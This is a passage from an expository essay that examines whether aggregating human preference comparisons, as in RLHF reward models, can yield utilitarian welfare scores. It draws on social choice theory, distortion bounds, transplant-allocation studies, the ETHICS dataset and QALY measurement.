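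Another objection is that comparing patients is the wrong task. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) argues that it confuses the means of a policy with its ends. The researchers asked 26 people to compare the results of whole allocation systems, such as years of life gained and deaths on the waiting list, then used a computer to find the policy that best matched those people's preferences. On average, life years gained got a weight of 0.37 and survival on the waiting list 0.28, while the transplant rates for two disadvantaged groups got about 0.1 each. In a simulation with historical records, the optimised policy achieved 95% of the best score possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the current American policy.

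Those percentages measure success by the 26 people's own values, so they don't show that the policy is closer to any theory. But participants could see how many lives each system would save, which people can't see when they choose between patient A and patient B. Real stakeholders might also have reasons to misstate their views. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026) discusses this strategic reporting and warns that a badly designed survey can distort a community's values. If a whole profession exaggerates in the same direction, surveying more of its members won't correct the result.

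### When people change their answers

Boerstler and colleagues designed their kidney study to test whether people give the same answer when asked the same question again. Participants answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the questions were repeated in a different layout. People departed from their usual answer about 1% of the time when one patient was better in nearly every respect, and roughly 10% to 18% of the time on questions that divided people. In the larger study, 47 of the 52 people changed their answer to a repeated question at least once.

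Carelessness doesn't seem to be the reason. People took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, and they changed their answers more often when their own weights gave the two patients similar scores. Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs of patients, and models of two different people agreed on about 74%. For a simulated person whose preferences never changed, the figure was 88%, so part of the disagreement comes from the fitting. Even allowing for that, people agreed with themselves only a little more than with other people.

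This kind of error is less worrying for a developer, because adding raters averages out wavering that differs from person to person, though it can take a very large number of them. On one question, people chose to give a kidney to the first of two patients 52.9% of the time. If that is the true figure for the population, a developer would need about 800 independent raters for a 95% chance that their majority matched the population's. Even then, the majority might well be wrong by utilitarian standards, because the first patient would gain 10 years from the kidney and the second would gain 20. The utilitarian answer is not quite certain, since the first patient had waited longer and had an elderly dependent.

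Aggregating raters' judgements can also hide minority views, a concern that Boerstler and colleagues take from *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023). If the people who agree with the theory are in the minority, aggregation discards the answers the developer wanted.

Some changes of mind are improvements. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the public about who should get a kidney, and four revised an opinion as they talked it through. Six said they were unsure of their judgements, and some said that more information about the patients might change their answers. A preference label records a hesitant first reaction and a considered judgement in the same way.

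The interviews also showed that people decide in very different ways. Half the participants used cut-offs or other uneven scales, for example caring whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built models that can represent such rules and fitted them to individuals in Boerstler and colleagues' data. One participant considered the years a patient would gain if the patient had no dependents but ignored them otherwise, which no utilitarian would do.

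The new models predicted about 90% of people's choices, but ordinary logistic regression did about as well. A developer can't tell from predictive accuracy alone whether a model has captured someone's rule, which could matter on unfamiliar cases. A single model of a whole population is also limited because it has to predict people who disagree. Dickerson and colleagues trained four small language models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people about patients who differed in age, drinking and dependents. The models' accuracy on the same people's later decisions rose from 54–58% to 69–77%, while a simple decision tree reached 78%.

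Pooling the verdicts of raters who use cut-offs can occasionally bring the result closer to utilitarianism than any one rater's verdicts. Suppose each rater cares only whether a patient would gain more than some number of years, and the raters' cut-offs are spread evenly between 0 and 25. The share of raters whose cut-off is met then rises in direct proportion to the years gained, which is how a utilitarian would value them if every year were equally good. This depends on the cut-offs being spread out. If most raters care only whether a patient has any dependents, the pooled score will jump at the first dependent and hardly change for the second or third, however many raters the developer adds.

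## Does adding up many people's preferences give a utilitarian score?

When a developer asks raters what is right, the raters can all be wrong. The developer could instead ask each rater which option would be better for them personally, and try to build a score that is highest where the total good is greatest. These answers are much closer to what utilitarians add up, provided that everyone affected gets to answer. But comparisons can still mislead, as in the earlier case where 60 people each gained a little and 40 each lost much more. Economists and computer scientists have worked out when this happens, how much well-being can be lost, and which other questions would help.

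### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for adding up people's utilities that doesn't assume utilitarianism. Suppose each person is consistent about risk, meaning that their preferences between gambles satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. Each person then has a utility function u and prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected utility. Suppose also that whoever chooses for the group is consistent about risk in the same sense, and is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member of the group is. Harsanyi proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities (plus a constant):

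W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ.

Multiplying people's utilities, as the Nash product does, would violate one of these conditions. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) cites the theorem to justify considering only weighted sums when combining people's preferences about an AI system's decisions.

Utilitarianism gives everyone equal weight, but Harsanyi's theorem allows unequal weights. The theorem also does not show that u measures well-being. The function u describes which gambles a person would take, and this can depend on how cautious they are about gambling with their own well-being. Amartya Sen raised this second objection in the 1970s, and John Weymark later developed it.

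Suppose well-being runs from 0 to 100, and Ann and Ben are each indifferent between 36 for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of 100 and a 40% chance of 0. If we set each person's utility to 0 at the bottom of the scale and 1 at the top, it must be 0.6 at 36. A planner can give each of them 36, or give one of them 100 and the other 0. The equal split has the higher sum of utilities (1.2 against 1.0), so Harsanyi's formula with equal weights favours it, but the unequal split has the higher total well-being (100 against 72), so a classical utilitarian would choose that one.

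Harsanyi's defenders can reply that people's attitudes to risk are the best measure we have of how much better one outcome is for them than another. On this view, Ann's well-being in the middle case was 60, and 36 was a mistake. That may be right, but it is a claim about the nature of well-being that the theorem doesn't prove.

### Comparing one person's gain with another's

Even if u measures well-being, it has no natural unit. Multiplying all of Ann's utilities by ten changes none of her choices but makes her count ten times as much in the sum. To add her gains to Ben's, a developer needs a way to compare the two, and Ann's and Ben's choices don't provide one.

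Researchers usually make different people's utilities comparable by convention, for example by putting them all on a scale from 0 to 1. If each person's worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1, a patient choosing between treatment and death counts the same as a visitor choosing between two hospital menus. A utilitarian would object, because the patient has far more to gain. A looser convention lets the visitor's utilities run from 0.50 to 0.51, but then someone has to decide that the visitor has so little at stake.

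Arrow's theorem, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951, shows that no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking while meeting three modest conditions: if everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B; the group's ranking of A and B depends only on how people rank those two; and no single person always gets their way. Utilitarianism avoids the problem by using the sizes of people's gains, though Sen showed that sizes help only if we can compare them between people. A method that learns only from which option people prefer must violate one of the conditions, and standard reward modelling violates the second.

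### Why standard training produces a Borda count

The Borda count of an option is the average share of people who prefer it to another option drawn at random. A short argument shows that a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks options in this order. Suppose the developer knows the share P(y over z) for every pair, draws the two options in each comparison independently from one pool, and lets the reward model give each option any score at all. The slope of the average loss with respect to the score r(y) is then proportional to

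average over z of [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y over z)].

At the best fit, every slope is zero, so the average win rate that the model predicts for each option equals its actual average win rate, which is the Borda count. The predicted rate depends on y only through r(y) and rises with r(y), so the option with the higher Borda count must have the higher score.

Halpern and colleagues trace the key equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournament results. Average win rate is a sensible measure of a player's strength in a tournament, but it can be a misleading measure of well-being, as the example of a town with three possible projects shows. The middle columns show how much each project is worth to each resident in a group, on a scale that allows comparisons between people.

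| Project | Each of six residents | Each of four residents | Average | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.60 | 60% |
| Library | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.52 | 70% |
| Library with shorter hours | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.42 | 20% |

The pool does the most good on average and beats each library plan with 60% of the vote. But the full library has the highest Borda count, because everyone prefers it to the version with shorter hours. If every pair appears equally often in the comparisons, the fitted reward model scores the full library about 0.3 above the pool, and a policy trained on that score would build the full library. Without the shorter-hours option, the pool would lead by 0.41. Adding an option that nobody ranks first therefore reverses the order of the other two, which Arrow's second condition rules out.

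In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that a reward model can get the order wrong even when the majority sides with average utility on every pair. Chatbots are especially exposed to this problem. Halpern and colleagues note that a model's sampled answers often include many paraphrases of one another, so the number of near-copies can affect the scores. One remedy they describe gives less weight to answers that are similar to many others, but the developer then has to decide how to measure similarity.

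Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before training and record only the winner. An option's average win rate then depends only on how many contests it wins. Ranking options this way is another old voting method, the Copeland rule. It works well in the town, where the pool wins two contests and the full library wins one. But the Copeland rule counts a 51% majority the same as a unanimous vote, so it discards even the limited information in the percentages.

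### When a majority gains little and a minority loses a lot

Suppose eight people value X at 0.6 and Y at 0.5, while two people value X at 0 and Y at 1. If everyone picks the option they value more, X wins 80% of comparisons, and the reward model scores it 1.39 higher than Y. With just two options, X also wins under Borda, Copeland and simple majority vote. But a utilitarian would choose Y, because its average value is 0.60 and X's is only 0.48.

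Siththaranjan and colleagues give a hypothetical example with the same structure. A company trains a college admissions chatbot on ratings from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave it out, which helps most users a little but may leave a few unable to afford college.

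They also ran a small simulation in which the options were numbers from 0 to 1. An option below 0.8 was worth its own number to everyone. An option above 0.8 was worth twice its number to half the population and nothing to the other half, so its average value was still its own number. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count, under which an option with an average value of 0.7 wins 80% of its comparisons and one with an average value of 0.9 wins only 50%.

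People don't always pick the option they value more, and their mistakes can carry information about how strong their preferences are. Suppose each person chooses X with probability σ(β × how much more they value X), where β measures how decisive people are. (This is a different β from the one in the training objective.) If β is 5, each of the eight people who slightly prefer X picks it only 62% of the time, while the two who strongly prefer Y almost always pick Y. X's share is then 49.9%, so Y narrowly wins, whereas X would get 80% if everyone always picked the option they valued more. If β is 1, X gets 47%, and if β is 10, it gets 58%. Comparisons therefore reflect the strength of preferences better when people are less decisive, so a developer who trains raters to be more consistent could lose useful information.

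### Why comparisons cannot identify average utility

Suppose instead that the two people who prefer Y do so only slightly, valuing X at 0.45 and Y at 0.5. If people always pick what they value more, X still wins 80% of the time, but it now has the higher average, at 0.57 against 0.50. Both populations produce the same data, yet Y has the higher average in one and X in the other, so no method of analysis can get both right. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that any learning algorithm that sees only pooled comparisons, even an unlimited number of them, will rank average utilities wrongly for some population.

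Random mistakes don't remove the problem. In the original example with β = 5, the vote was almost exactly even, although Y was better by 0.12 on average. Ten people who valued X and Y equally would also split evenly.

Voting could measure total utility if a person's chance of choosing an option rose linearly with the strength of their preference, but the logistic curve flattens out as preferences get stronger. When β is 5, a preference of 0.1 raises that chance 12 percentage points above one half. A preference of 1, ten times as strong, raises it 49 points, only about four times as much.

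Siththaranjan and colleagues also identify a condition under which comparisons do rank options by average utility. It concerns the differences between each person's utility for an option and the population average for that option. These differences must follow the same distribution for every option, be independent between options, and have some spread near zero, as in common distributions such as the normal. For example, if opinions of every holiday destination vary in the same way around different averages, the destination with the higher average will usually win a comparison, and the Borda count will rank the destinations by average utility.

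The condition is plausible when people differ in many small and unrelated ways. It fails in the ten-person example, where the differences for X are +0.12 for eight people and −0.48 for two, and for Y they are −0.10 and +0.40. The people who lose most from X gain most from Y. Many moral choices that matter most to a utilitarian are like this, because they impose a large loss on a few people to give many a small benefit, or the reverse. Even when the condition holds, it guarantees only the order of the options, and a policy that has to weigh risks also needs the sizes of the gaps between them.

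The flattening has one advantage. Fully counting strong preferences would give great influence to whoever has the most extreme ones, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. A utilitarian would accept that influence if the preferences reflected real gains and losses, but would want to check that they did.

### How much well-being can be lost?

A method that sometimes picks the wrong option might still pick one that is nearly as good. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the possible loss using distortion, an idea adapted from voting theory. They divide the best achievable average utility by the average utility a method delivers, and take the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and 2 means that in the worst case people get half the average utility they could have had. The calculation assumes that utilities lie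 between 0 and 1, that everyone is equally decisive, and that the number of comparisons is unlimited.

Some loss is unavoidable. When each person makes one comparison and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

At β = 5 this is about 2.5, so no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best average utility.

The proof uses a population whose votes don't show a developer which option is best. There are 100 options, one of which is special. Just under a fifth of people value the special option at 1 and the rest at 0. Everyone else values the special option at 0 and the other 99 at 0.1. When β is 5, the small group almost always votes for the special option, and the large group votes against it 62% of the time. These effects cancel, so every comparison between two options splits evenly. Any method will therefore usually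 miss the special option, and people will get an average value of 0.08 instead of 0.20.

Gölz and colleagues also prove that when standard RLHF has no penalty for moving away from the starting model, its distortion is at most the square of the bound above. The table shows both results as shares of the best average utility.

| β | Chance of choosing an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Most that any method can guarantee | Proven minimum for RLHF without the penalty |
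|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 92% | 85% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 39% | 16% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 20% | 4% |

These are worst cases, and a typical population may do much better. Gölz and colleagues consider a β of 4.6, at which someone picks a worthless option over a perfect one 1% of the time, and call the resulting bound of 2.34 "quite reasonable". It may be reasonable for a rule that has to work on every population. But a utilitarian developer would still want to know whether their own population resembled the bad cases, and might not be able to tell from comparisons alone.

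### Nash learning

An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback reaches the best possible guarantee. It treats training as a game between two policies, rather than using a reward model to give each answer a single score. Each policy produces an answer, and the one whose answer more people prefer wins. Training looks for a policy that no rival beats more than half the time. If one option beats every other in a majority vote, the unpenalised version always chooses it. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by the same margin, it chooses each a third of the time.

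The guarantee follows from that definition. A policy that no rival beats must at least tie with the policy that has the highest average utility. The logistic curve distorts the strength of preferences only by a limited factor, so the average utility of a policy that ties with the best one cannot be lower by more than that factor. Gölz and colleagues show that this holds however the developer chooses the comparisons. They show that it also holds with the penalty, if we compare the policy with others that stay equally close to the starting model.

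In the town, Nash learning would choose the pool, which is the utilitarian choice. In the ten-person example with decisive voters, it would choose X, as standard training does, because X beats the only other option. Nash learning uses majority votes better than standard training does, but it can't recover information that those votes lack.

With the penalty, standard training can do far worse than Nash learning. Suppose almost all comparisons involve an option C that nearly everyone loves but that the starting model almost never produces. Of the other two options, 97% of people value A at 0.2 and B at 0, while 3% value only B, at 1. With β at 5, A wins 3.2% of its comparisons with C, and B wins 3.6% because the 3% almost always prefer it to C. The reward model therefore scores B above A. The penalty prevents the policy from moving to C, so it moves to B, which has an average value of 0.03,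 compared with 0.19 for A. Gölz and colleagues prove that the worst loss of this kind grows exponentially with β, and that it has no limit if the developer can choose the pairs freely.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace the exponential loss to the mismatch between the answers people compare and those the starting model produces. When the two match, and training limits extreme scores, the distortion of standard RLHF grows only in proportion to β, as it does for the best possible method. A lay summary of the paper describes the resulting model as nearly as useful on average as the best possible one. That seems too generous when the policy is free to move far from its starting point, because the limit of about 40% at β = 5 applies to every method. Still, the result gives developers a practical reason to collect comparisons on answers from the model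 they are about to train, since reusing an old dataset on a new model risks the exponential loss.

### Reward models that overrule everyone

The Borda result assumes that the reward model can score each answer independently. Real reward models use the same parameters for every answer. This lets them score new answers, but it can also prevent them from ranking one answer above another even when every rater prefers it. Ge, Halpern and colleagues proved this in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) for linear reward models, which multiply each feature of an answer by a weight and add the results.

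A reward model can rank two options in the opposite order from its only rater, as in this example adapted from Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. The rater values an option at 0.1 times its first feature plus its second feature. Option A has features (1, 0), B has (0, 0) and C has (−0.01, 0.01), so their values are 0.1, 0 and 0.009, and the rater prefers C to B. The reward model has a limit on the overall size of its weights. Two of the three comparisons involve A, which differs from the others mainly in the first feature, so the best fit puts nearly all the weight on that feature. C then scores about −0.01 and B scores 0, so the model ranks B above C. With several raters, disagreement can restrict the weights in the same way without any explicit limit.

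Hollender and Kraiczy prove that more flexible models, such as polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with one hidden layer, can also overrule a unanimous preference. They also show that linear models respect unanimous preferences under idealised conditions, where the comparisons cover every direction of difference between options evenly and all the differences are the same size. This suggests that choosing the comparisons more carefully might help. Modern reward models are far larger than the ones in these proofs, so how often they overrule unanimous preferences is an open question.

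Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, instead add a small correction to each option's linear score, enough to make the scores agree with every unanimous preference and with as many majority preferences as possible. The corrections exist only for options in the training data, so a deployed system must use the linear score alone. They therefore train the linear score to need as few corrections as possible. On a dataset with labels from individual raters, this linear score broke the unanimity and majority requirements 16% less often than an ordinary linear Bradley-Terry model.

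A utilitarian score has to meet only one of the two requirements: if everyone gains more from A than from B, it must rank A first, because A has the higher total. It doesn't have to agree with majorities. In the ten-person example, a reward model that followed every majority would choose X, and so would be less utilitarian than one that sometimes went against the majority to favour people with more at stake.

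### Asking each person for more

If pooled comparisons leave out the strength of preferences, a developer can try to collect it. One easy way is to ask each person two questions and record that the same person answered both. In the example with 100 options, suppose each person compares the special option with two others. The small group chooses the special option both times about 99% of the time, and the large group about 14% of the time. Overall, 31% of people choose it twice. For any other option, compared with two ordinary ones, the figure is 25%. The paired answers therefore distinguish the special option from the rest, even though it still wins exactly half of its comparisons.

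The developer has to use this pattern, though. Standard training treats the two answers as unrelated. Gölz and colleagues show that the limit on distortion still applies to RLHF and Nash learning even when each person answers several questions. Datasets also often omit who gave each answer.

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion, that one comparison per person can be enough to find the option with the highest average utility. This result assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an option's features, that everyone's weights, treated as a vector, have the same length, and that the developer can find two options whose features differ in any chosen direction.

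Suppose the developer asks each person to compare two options that differ in a random direction q, and records q if the person prefers the first option and −q if they prefer the second. Over many questions, the average of one person's recorded vectors would point in the same direction as that person's weights. Because everyone's weights have the same length, averaging the recorded vectors of many people gives a multiple of the average weights, even if each person answers only once. This is enough for a utilitarian, because the average weights determine the average utility of every option.

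This doesn't contradict the impossibility results, because the equal lengths supply the missing comparison between people. In the ten-person example, the eight who hardly care about the choice between X and Y would have to care more about something else, which the developer would discover by asking about everything. If some people have less at stake overall, the method gives them too much influence. Ge and colleagues also show that measuring how unequally an option's benefits are distributed takes more than a single comparison per person. Two comparisons are enough, as is one graded comparison, in which people indicate whether their preference is strong or weak. Inequality matters in some theories of welfare, but not in utilitarianism, which ranks options by total benefit.

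Graded answers could also help a developer who doesn't want to assume equal lengths. In the ten-person example, eight people would report a weak preference for X and two a strong preference for Y. But the developer would still have to decide how many weak preferences outweigh a strong one, and people may draw the line between weak and strong in different places.

Halpern and colleagues review two other ways to learn more from each rater. One is to ask for the best of three options, which shows that the same person prefers the winner to both of the others. In one model of preferences, this is enough, under suitable conditions, to identify the population's preferences almost completely. The other is to record response times, which may help because people tend to take longer over close decisions. The kidney study described earlier offers some support for this, and raters don't have to do anything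 extra. But some people read slowly, and some hesitate because a decision is painful rather than close, so a developer would need to compare each response time with that person's usual speed.

One could also fit a separate reward model to each person and average the scores, as the voting system for self-driving cars did with its visitors' weights. This runs into the problem of units again. Suppose two people have equally much at stake, but one chooses their preferred option 95% of the time and the other 75% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model gives the first person a score gap of 2.94 between the options and the second a gap of 1.10, so the first counts nearly three times as much in the average only because their choices are more consistent.

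### Modelling the disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each option a range of possible scores instead of a single number. In one version, the reward model learns the average and spread for each option that make the observed choices as probable as possible. A wide spread suggests that the raters disagreed or were judging by different standards.

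They tested the method on chatbot answers that raters had compared for helpfulness in half the data and for harmlessness in the other half, with no labels recording which standard was used. When they trained on the helpfulness data alone, the differences between answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores. The figure was 77% for the harmlessness data and 53% for the combined data, so the method detected the conflict between the two standards without labels identifying them.

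The extra information also made the reward model less likely to score harmful answers above safe ones. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, an ordinary reward model did this 25% of the time. A second version of the method, which scored each answer by the bottom end of its range, did it 13% of the time, and its accuracy in judging helpfulness was only two percentage points lower.

For a utilitarian developer, the method is more useful as a warning than as a solution, because it still learns from comparisons and so cannot recover average utility in general. Scoring options by the bottom of their range can also conflict with utilitarianism. If one option gives nine people 1 and a tenth person 0, and another gives all ten 0.5, the first has the higher average (0.9 against 0.5) but the worse lowest value (0 against 0.5).

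### Asking for numbers

The most direct remedy is to ask people to rate on a numerical scale how good each option would be for them, and to fit the reward model to their ratings. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a model fitted by least squares converges to the average rating. This happens because the mean is the number with the smallest average squared distance from a set of ratings. In the ten-person example, the model would learn 0.48 for X and 0.60 for Y, so it would choose Y.

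Adding up people's preferences gives a utilitarian score only if the ratings are honest and on a common scale. One person's 7 out of 10 may be another's 9. Money provides a common unit, and Whitfill and Slocum's study of chatbot answers used the amounts people said they would pay. But a dollar is usually worth less to a rich person than to a poor one, so adding up dollars gives the rich too much weight.

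People also have a reason to exaggerate if they know how the developer will use their ratings. The eight people who slightly prefer X could rate it 1 and rate Y 0. X would then average 0.80 and Y 0.20, the same shares they would get in a vote. When people compare options instead of rating them, they can still sometimes gain under a Borda count by misreporting their order of preference. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that holding a separate vote on each decision the system will face removes the incentive to lie, because each vote counts only which option a person prefers, not how strongly. A developer who uses these votes therefore loses the information about strength that the ratings were meant to provide.

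## What if raters judge well-being and leave right and wrong to the theory?

A developer who wants utilitarian decisions could ask raters how good or bad a situation is for the person in it, rather than which action is right. A program could then add up the ratings and choose the action with the highest total. In the driving experiment, raters would judge how bad a broken leg or a death is without knowing whether the car had swerved. Omission bias would be much less likely to affect their answers, because they would not be judging an action.

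In the town with money for one project, raters would judge how much each person gains, and nobody would vote. If they judged treatment to be worth 50 units to a sick stranger and a smoother path one unit to a resident, utilitarianism would favour treatment, by a total of 500 to 100. The total would grow with the number of strangers treated, unlike a score fitted to moral votes. Raters would also have less reason to exaggerate than people who rate options that affect themselves.

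The program would still need to predict how each action could affect each person and how likely each effect is. It would also need numbers for well-being that it can meaningfully add, which are hard to get from comparisons.

### Ranking everyday situations

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, collected judgements of this kind for ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples about justice, duty, virtue, everyday morality and utilitarianism. For the utilitarian part, online workers wrote short scenarios and ranked them by how pleasant they were for the person involved. In one pair, someone eats something that looks sweet but tastes sour, either an apple or a capsule of laundry detergent. In another, someone learns that they have cancer, either on their birthday or at their wedding.

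Because tastes differ, the workers ranked scenarios from the viewpoint of "a typical person from the US". Seven other workers then re-ranked each neighbouring pair, and the researchers kept a set of scenarios only if a majority agreed with all its rankings. About 23,000 pairs remained.

These well-being ratings are closer to what a utilitarian needs than moral verdicts are, though they cover only pleasure and pain. Rating from a typical person's viewpoint also misses individual differences. A loud party may be pleasant for most people but miserable for someone with a migraine, and a utilitarian who knew about the migraine would count that misery.

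Hendrycks and colleagues trained language models to score scenarios using the same loss as for an ordinary reward model. The only difference was that raters judged which scenario was more pleasant. The table shows how often some models from 2020 ranked a pair correctly. The hard test consists of examples that were especially difficult for two smaller models.

| Model | Standard test | Hard test |
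|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |
| Average of word meanings, ignoring word order | 67.9% | 42.6% |
| GPT-3, with a few example ratings | 73.7% | 64.8% |
| BERT-large, trained on the task | 74.6% | 49.1% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge, trained on the task | 81.9% | 67.4% |

A model could rank most pairs correctly and still produce strange scores. RoBERTa-large, which got 79.5% on the standard test, scored winning $100,000 higher (15.2) than winning $101,000 (14.9). It scored "My cup is half full" at 0.2 and "My cup is half empty" at −1.7.

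### What newer models know about well-being

Reward models for chatbots learn from ratings of answers, not of situations, but they may still pick up what people find pleasant. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested five open reward models from 2024 on the ETHICS pairs without further training. They presented each scenario as a reply to the question "Is the following situation pleasant for the person?" On the standard test, the models scored the more pleasant scenario higher 41.7% to 58.5% of the time, about what guessing would achieve.

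The low accuracy was mostly due to the question. A story about a sour apple doesn't answer a yes-or-no question, so a model trained to score answers had little basis for scoring the happier story higher. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez changed the prompt to ask for a description of a pleasant situation, accuracy rose to between 69.3% and 78.7%. The models scored each scenario separately, so the order of the two couldn't affect the results, as it can in tests that show both at once. The model with the best result on a standard reward-model benchmark had the lowest accuracy with both prompts.

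These reward models therefore contain much information about pleasantness, but their scores reflect it only when the prompt asks for something pleasant. A chatbot trained to maximise these scores would aim to give answers that raters like, which is a different goal from improving anyone's life.

Models can also contain information about well-being without being trained on the task. Researchers used an OpenAI model that turns any text into a list of 1,536 numbers. They found the direction along which those numbers varied most across the ETHICS scenarios, and used the rankings only to decide which end was the pleasant one. Using each scenario's position along that direction, they identified the more pleasant scenario 73.7% of the time, almost as often as BERT-large did after training on the whole task.

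That figure comes from prompts that contained both scenarios. When the researchers rated each scenario alone, the best accuracy was 68.4%. This number is more relevant, because adding up well-being requires a score for each person's situation. It is barely higher than the 67.9% from averaging word meanings, so the line may partly separate cheerful words from gloomy ones. The 68.4% and the earlier figure are each the best of several models and prompts. Later models very likely do better, but a model can represent what is pleasant without choosing actions that bring it about.

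### From one person to many

Each ETHICS ranking concerns how pleasant a situation is for one person, so a model trained on the rankings never has to add one person's well-being to another's. Hendrycks and colleagues report that RoBERTa-large gave "I saved 1,000 peoples' lives today" a score of 8.8 and the same sentence with a million lives a score of 9.3. Those scores may be about right for how pleasant the day was for the rescuer, but they are much too close together to measure total well-being, because the second rescue saved a thousand times as many lives.

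The same model gave a higher score to pulling a lever that saves three people but kills one (−4.6) than to leaving the lever alone (−7.9). Hendrycks and colleagues describe this as in keeping with utilitarianism, but the model was trained to rate the narrator's well-being, and here the narrator is standing safely beside the track. To get a utilitarian verdict from such a model, a program should describe the situation of each person on the tracks, have the model score each description separately, and add the scores.

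Adding people's well-being scores is legitimate only if the sizes of the scores mean something, and rankings don't guarantee that. Suppose policy A would give two people scores of 3 and 3, and policy B would give them 1 and 4.5. Policy A has the higher total, 6 to 5.5. Squaring every score leaves each person's ranking of the policies unchanged, but policy B then has the higher total, 21.25 to 18.

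| Policy | First person | Second person | Sum | Sum of squared scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| B | 1 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 21.25 |

Squaring doesn't change the order of 1, 3 and 4.5, so both sets of scores rank every pair of situations correctly and would get 100% on a test of ranking accuracy. But A has the larger sum before squaring and B has the larger sum afterwards, so using two models with perfect ranking accuracy can lead to opposite choices of policy.

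The training loss doesn't help to choose between the original scores and the squared ones. If the data contain one correct ranking for each pair of these three situations, the average loss is about 0.12 for the original scores and 0.0001 for the squared ones, because squaring widens the gaps. Training would favour the squared scores even if the original ones were the true values. Data on how often the seven workers disagreed might have limited the gaps, but the dataset records only the final ranking. The rate of agreement would still have been a poor measure of well-being, as the earlier examples of near-unanimous choices showed.

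Hendrycks and colleagues chose rankings over numerical ratings partly because a utility function is fixed only up to a positive affine transformation, which means multiplying every value by the same positive number and adding a constant. Such a change can't reverse the order of A and B, so it would be harmless here. But that result applies to utilities derived from choices between gambles. Rankings of situations that are certain allow any transformation that preserves order, including squaring.

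Even adding the same constant to every score can change which policy has the larger total when the number of people varies. If one policy leads to three people with scores of 2 and another to two people with scores of 4, the second has the larger total, 8 against 6. If every score is raised by 10, the first has the larger total, 36 against 28. A utilitarian who compares populations of different sizes therefore needs a meaningful zero as well as a meaningful unit.

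Whitfill and Slocum prove a similar result for a single developer choosing between two chatbots, so the problem doesn't come only from combining different people's judgements. Suppose one chatbot is better on a medical question and the other on a question of style. Two developers could agree on which answer is better in each case, yet prefer different chatbots because they weigh the two questions differently. Their rankings of the answers would be identical, so no training method that uses only rankings could choose correctly for both.

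### Measuring well-being on a common scale

One answer is to ask raters how much they would pay for an option, not just which one they would choose. Whitfill and Slocum found that this took raters roughly 6% to 10% longer per example. In one test, raters also said which of two models they preferred overall, which they could do because the models differed on only three prompts. Training on the amounts favoured the preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for training on choices. But Whitfill and Slocum suggest dividing each rater's amounts by how much that rater's answers vary. This is reasonable when all the raters are estimating one developer's preferences. If the amounts measured the raters' own well-being, dividing them this way would treat every rater as having equally much at stake.

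Health economists have worked on a version of this problem for decades. They multiply the years a person lives by a weight for the quality of those years, where 0 is being dead and 1 is full health. The result is a number of quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. QALYs have a unit and a zero, so a health service can add them across patients. Economists have two standard ways of finding the weights.

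In a time trade-off, people say how many years in full health would be as good as a longer period with a health problem. *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade‐off* (Lipman, Attema and Versteegh, 2022) gives the example of someone who finds ten years in a wheelchair as good as eight in full health. For that person, a year in a wheelchair has a weight of 8/10, or 0.8.

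In a standard gamble, people choose between living with the problem for certain and a treatment that brings full health with probability p and immediate death otherwise. The interviewer varies p until the person finds the two options equally good, and that p is the weight. Someone who would accept at most a 15% risk of death gives the problem a weight of 0.85. The method yields the kind of utility that is summed in Harsanyi's theorem, and it raises the same doubt about whether attitudes to risk measure well-being.

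These methods can also record when people judge a state to be worse than death. Interviewers describe ten years in full health followed by ten in the bad state, and ask how many healthy years alone would be as good. An answer of nine gives a weight of (9 − 10)/10, or −0.1. Janssen, Oppe and colleagues (2013), in *Introducing the composite time trade-off*, tried this approach on 121 people, and average weights for ten states ranged from 0.946 to −0.104. According to *EQ-5D population norms for England*, in August 2026 NICE, which assesses treatments for England's health service, adopted weights from a similar exercise with 1,200 British adults.

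### When two methods disagree

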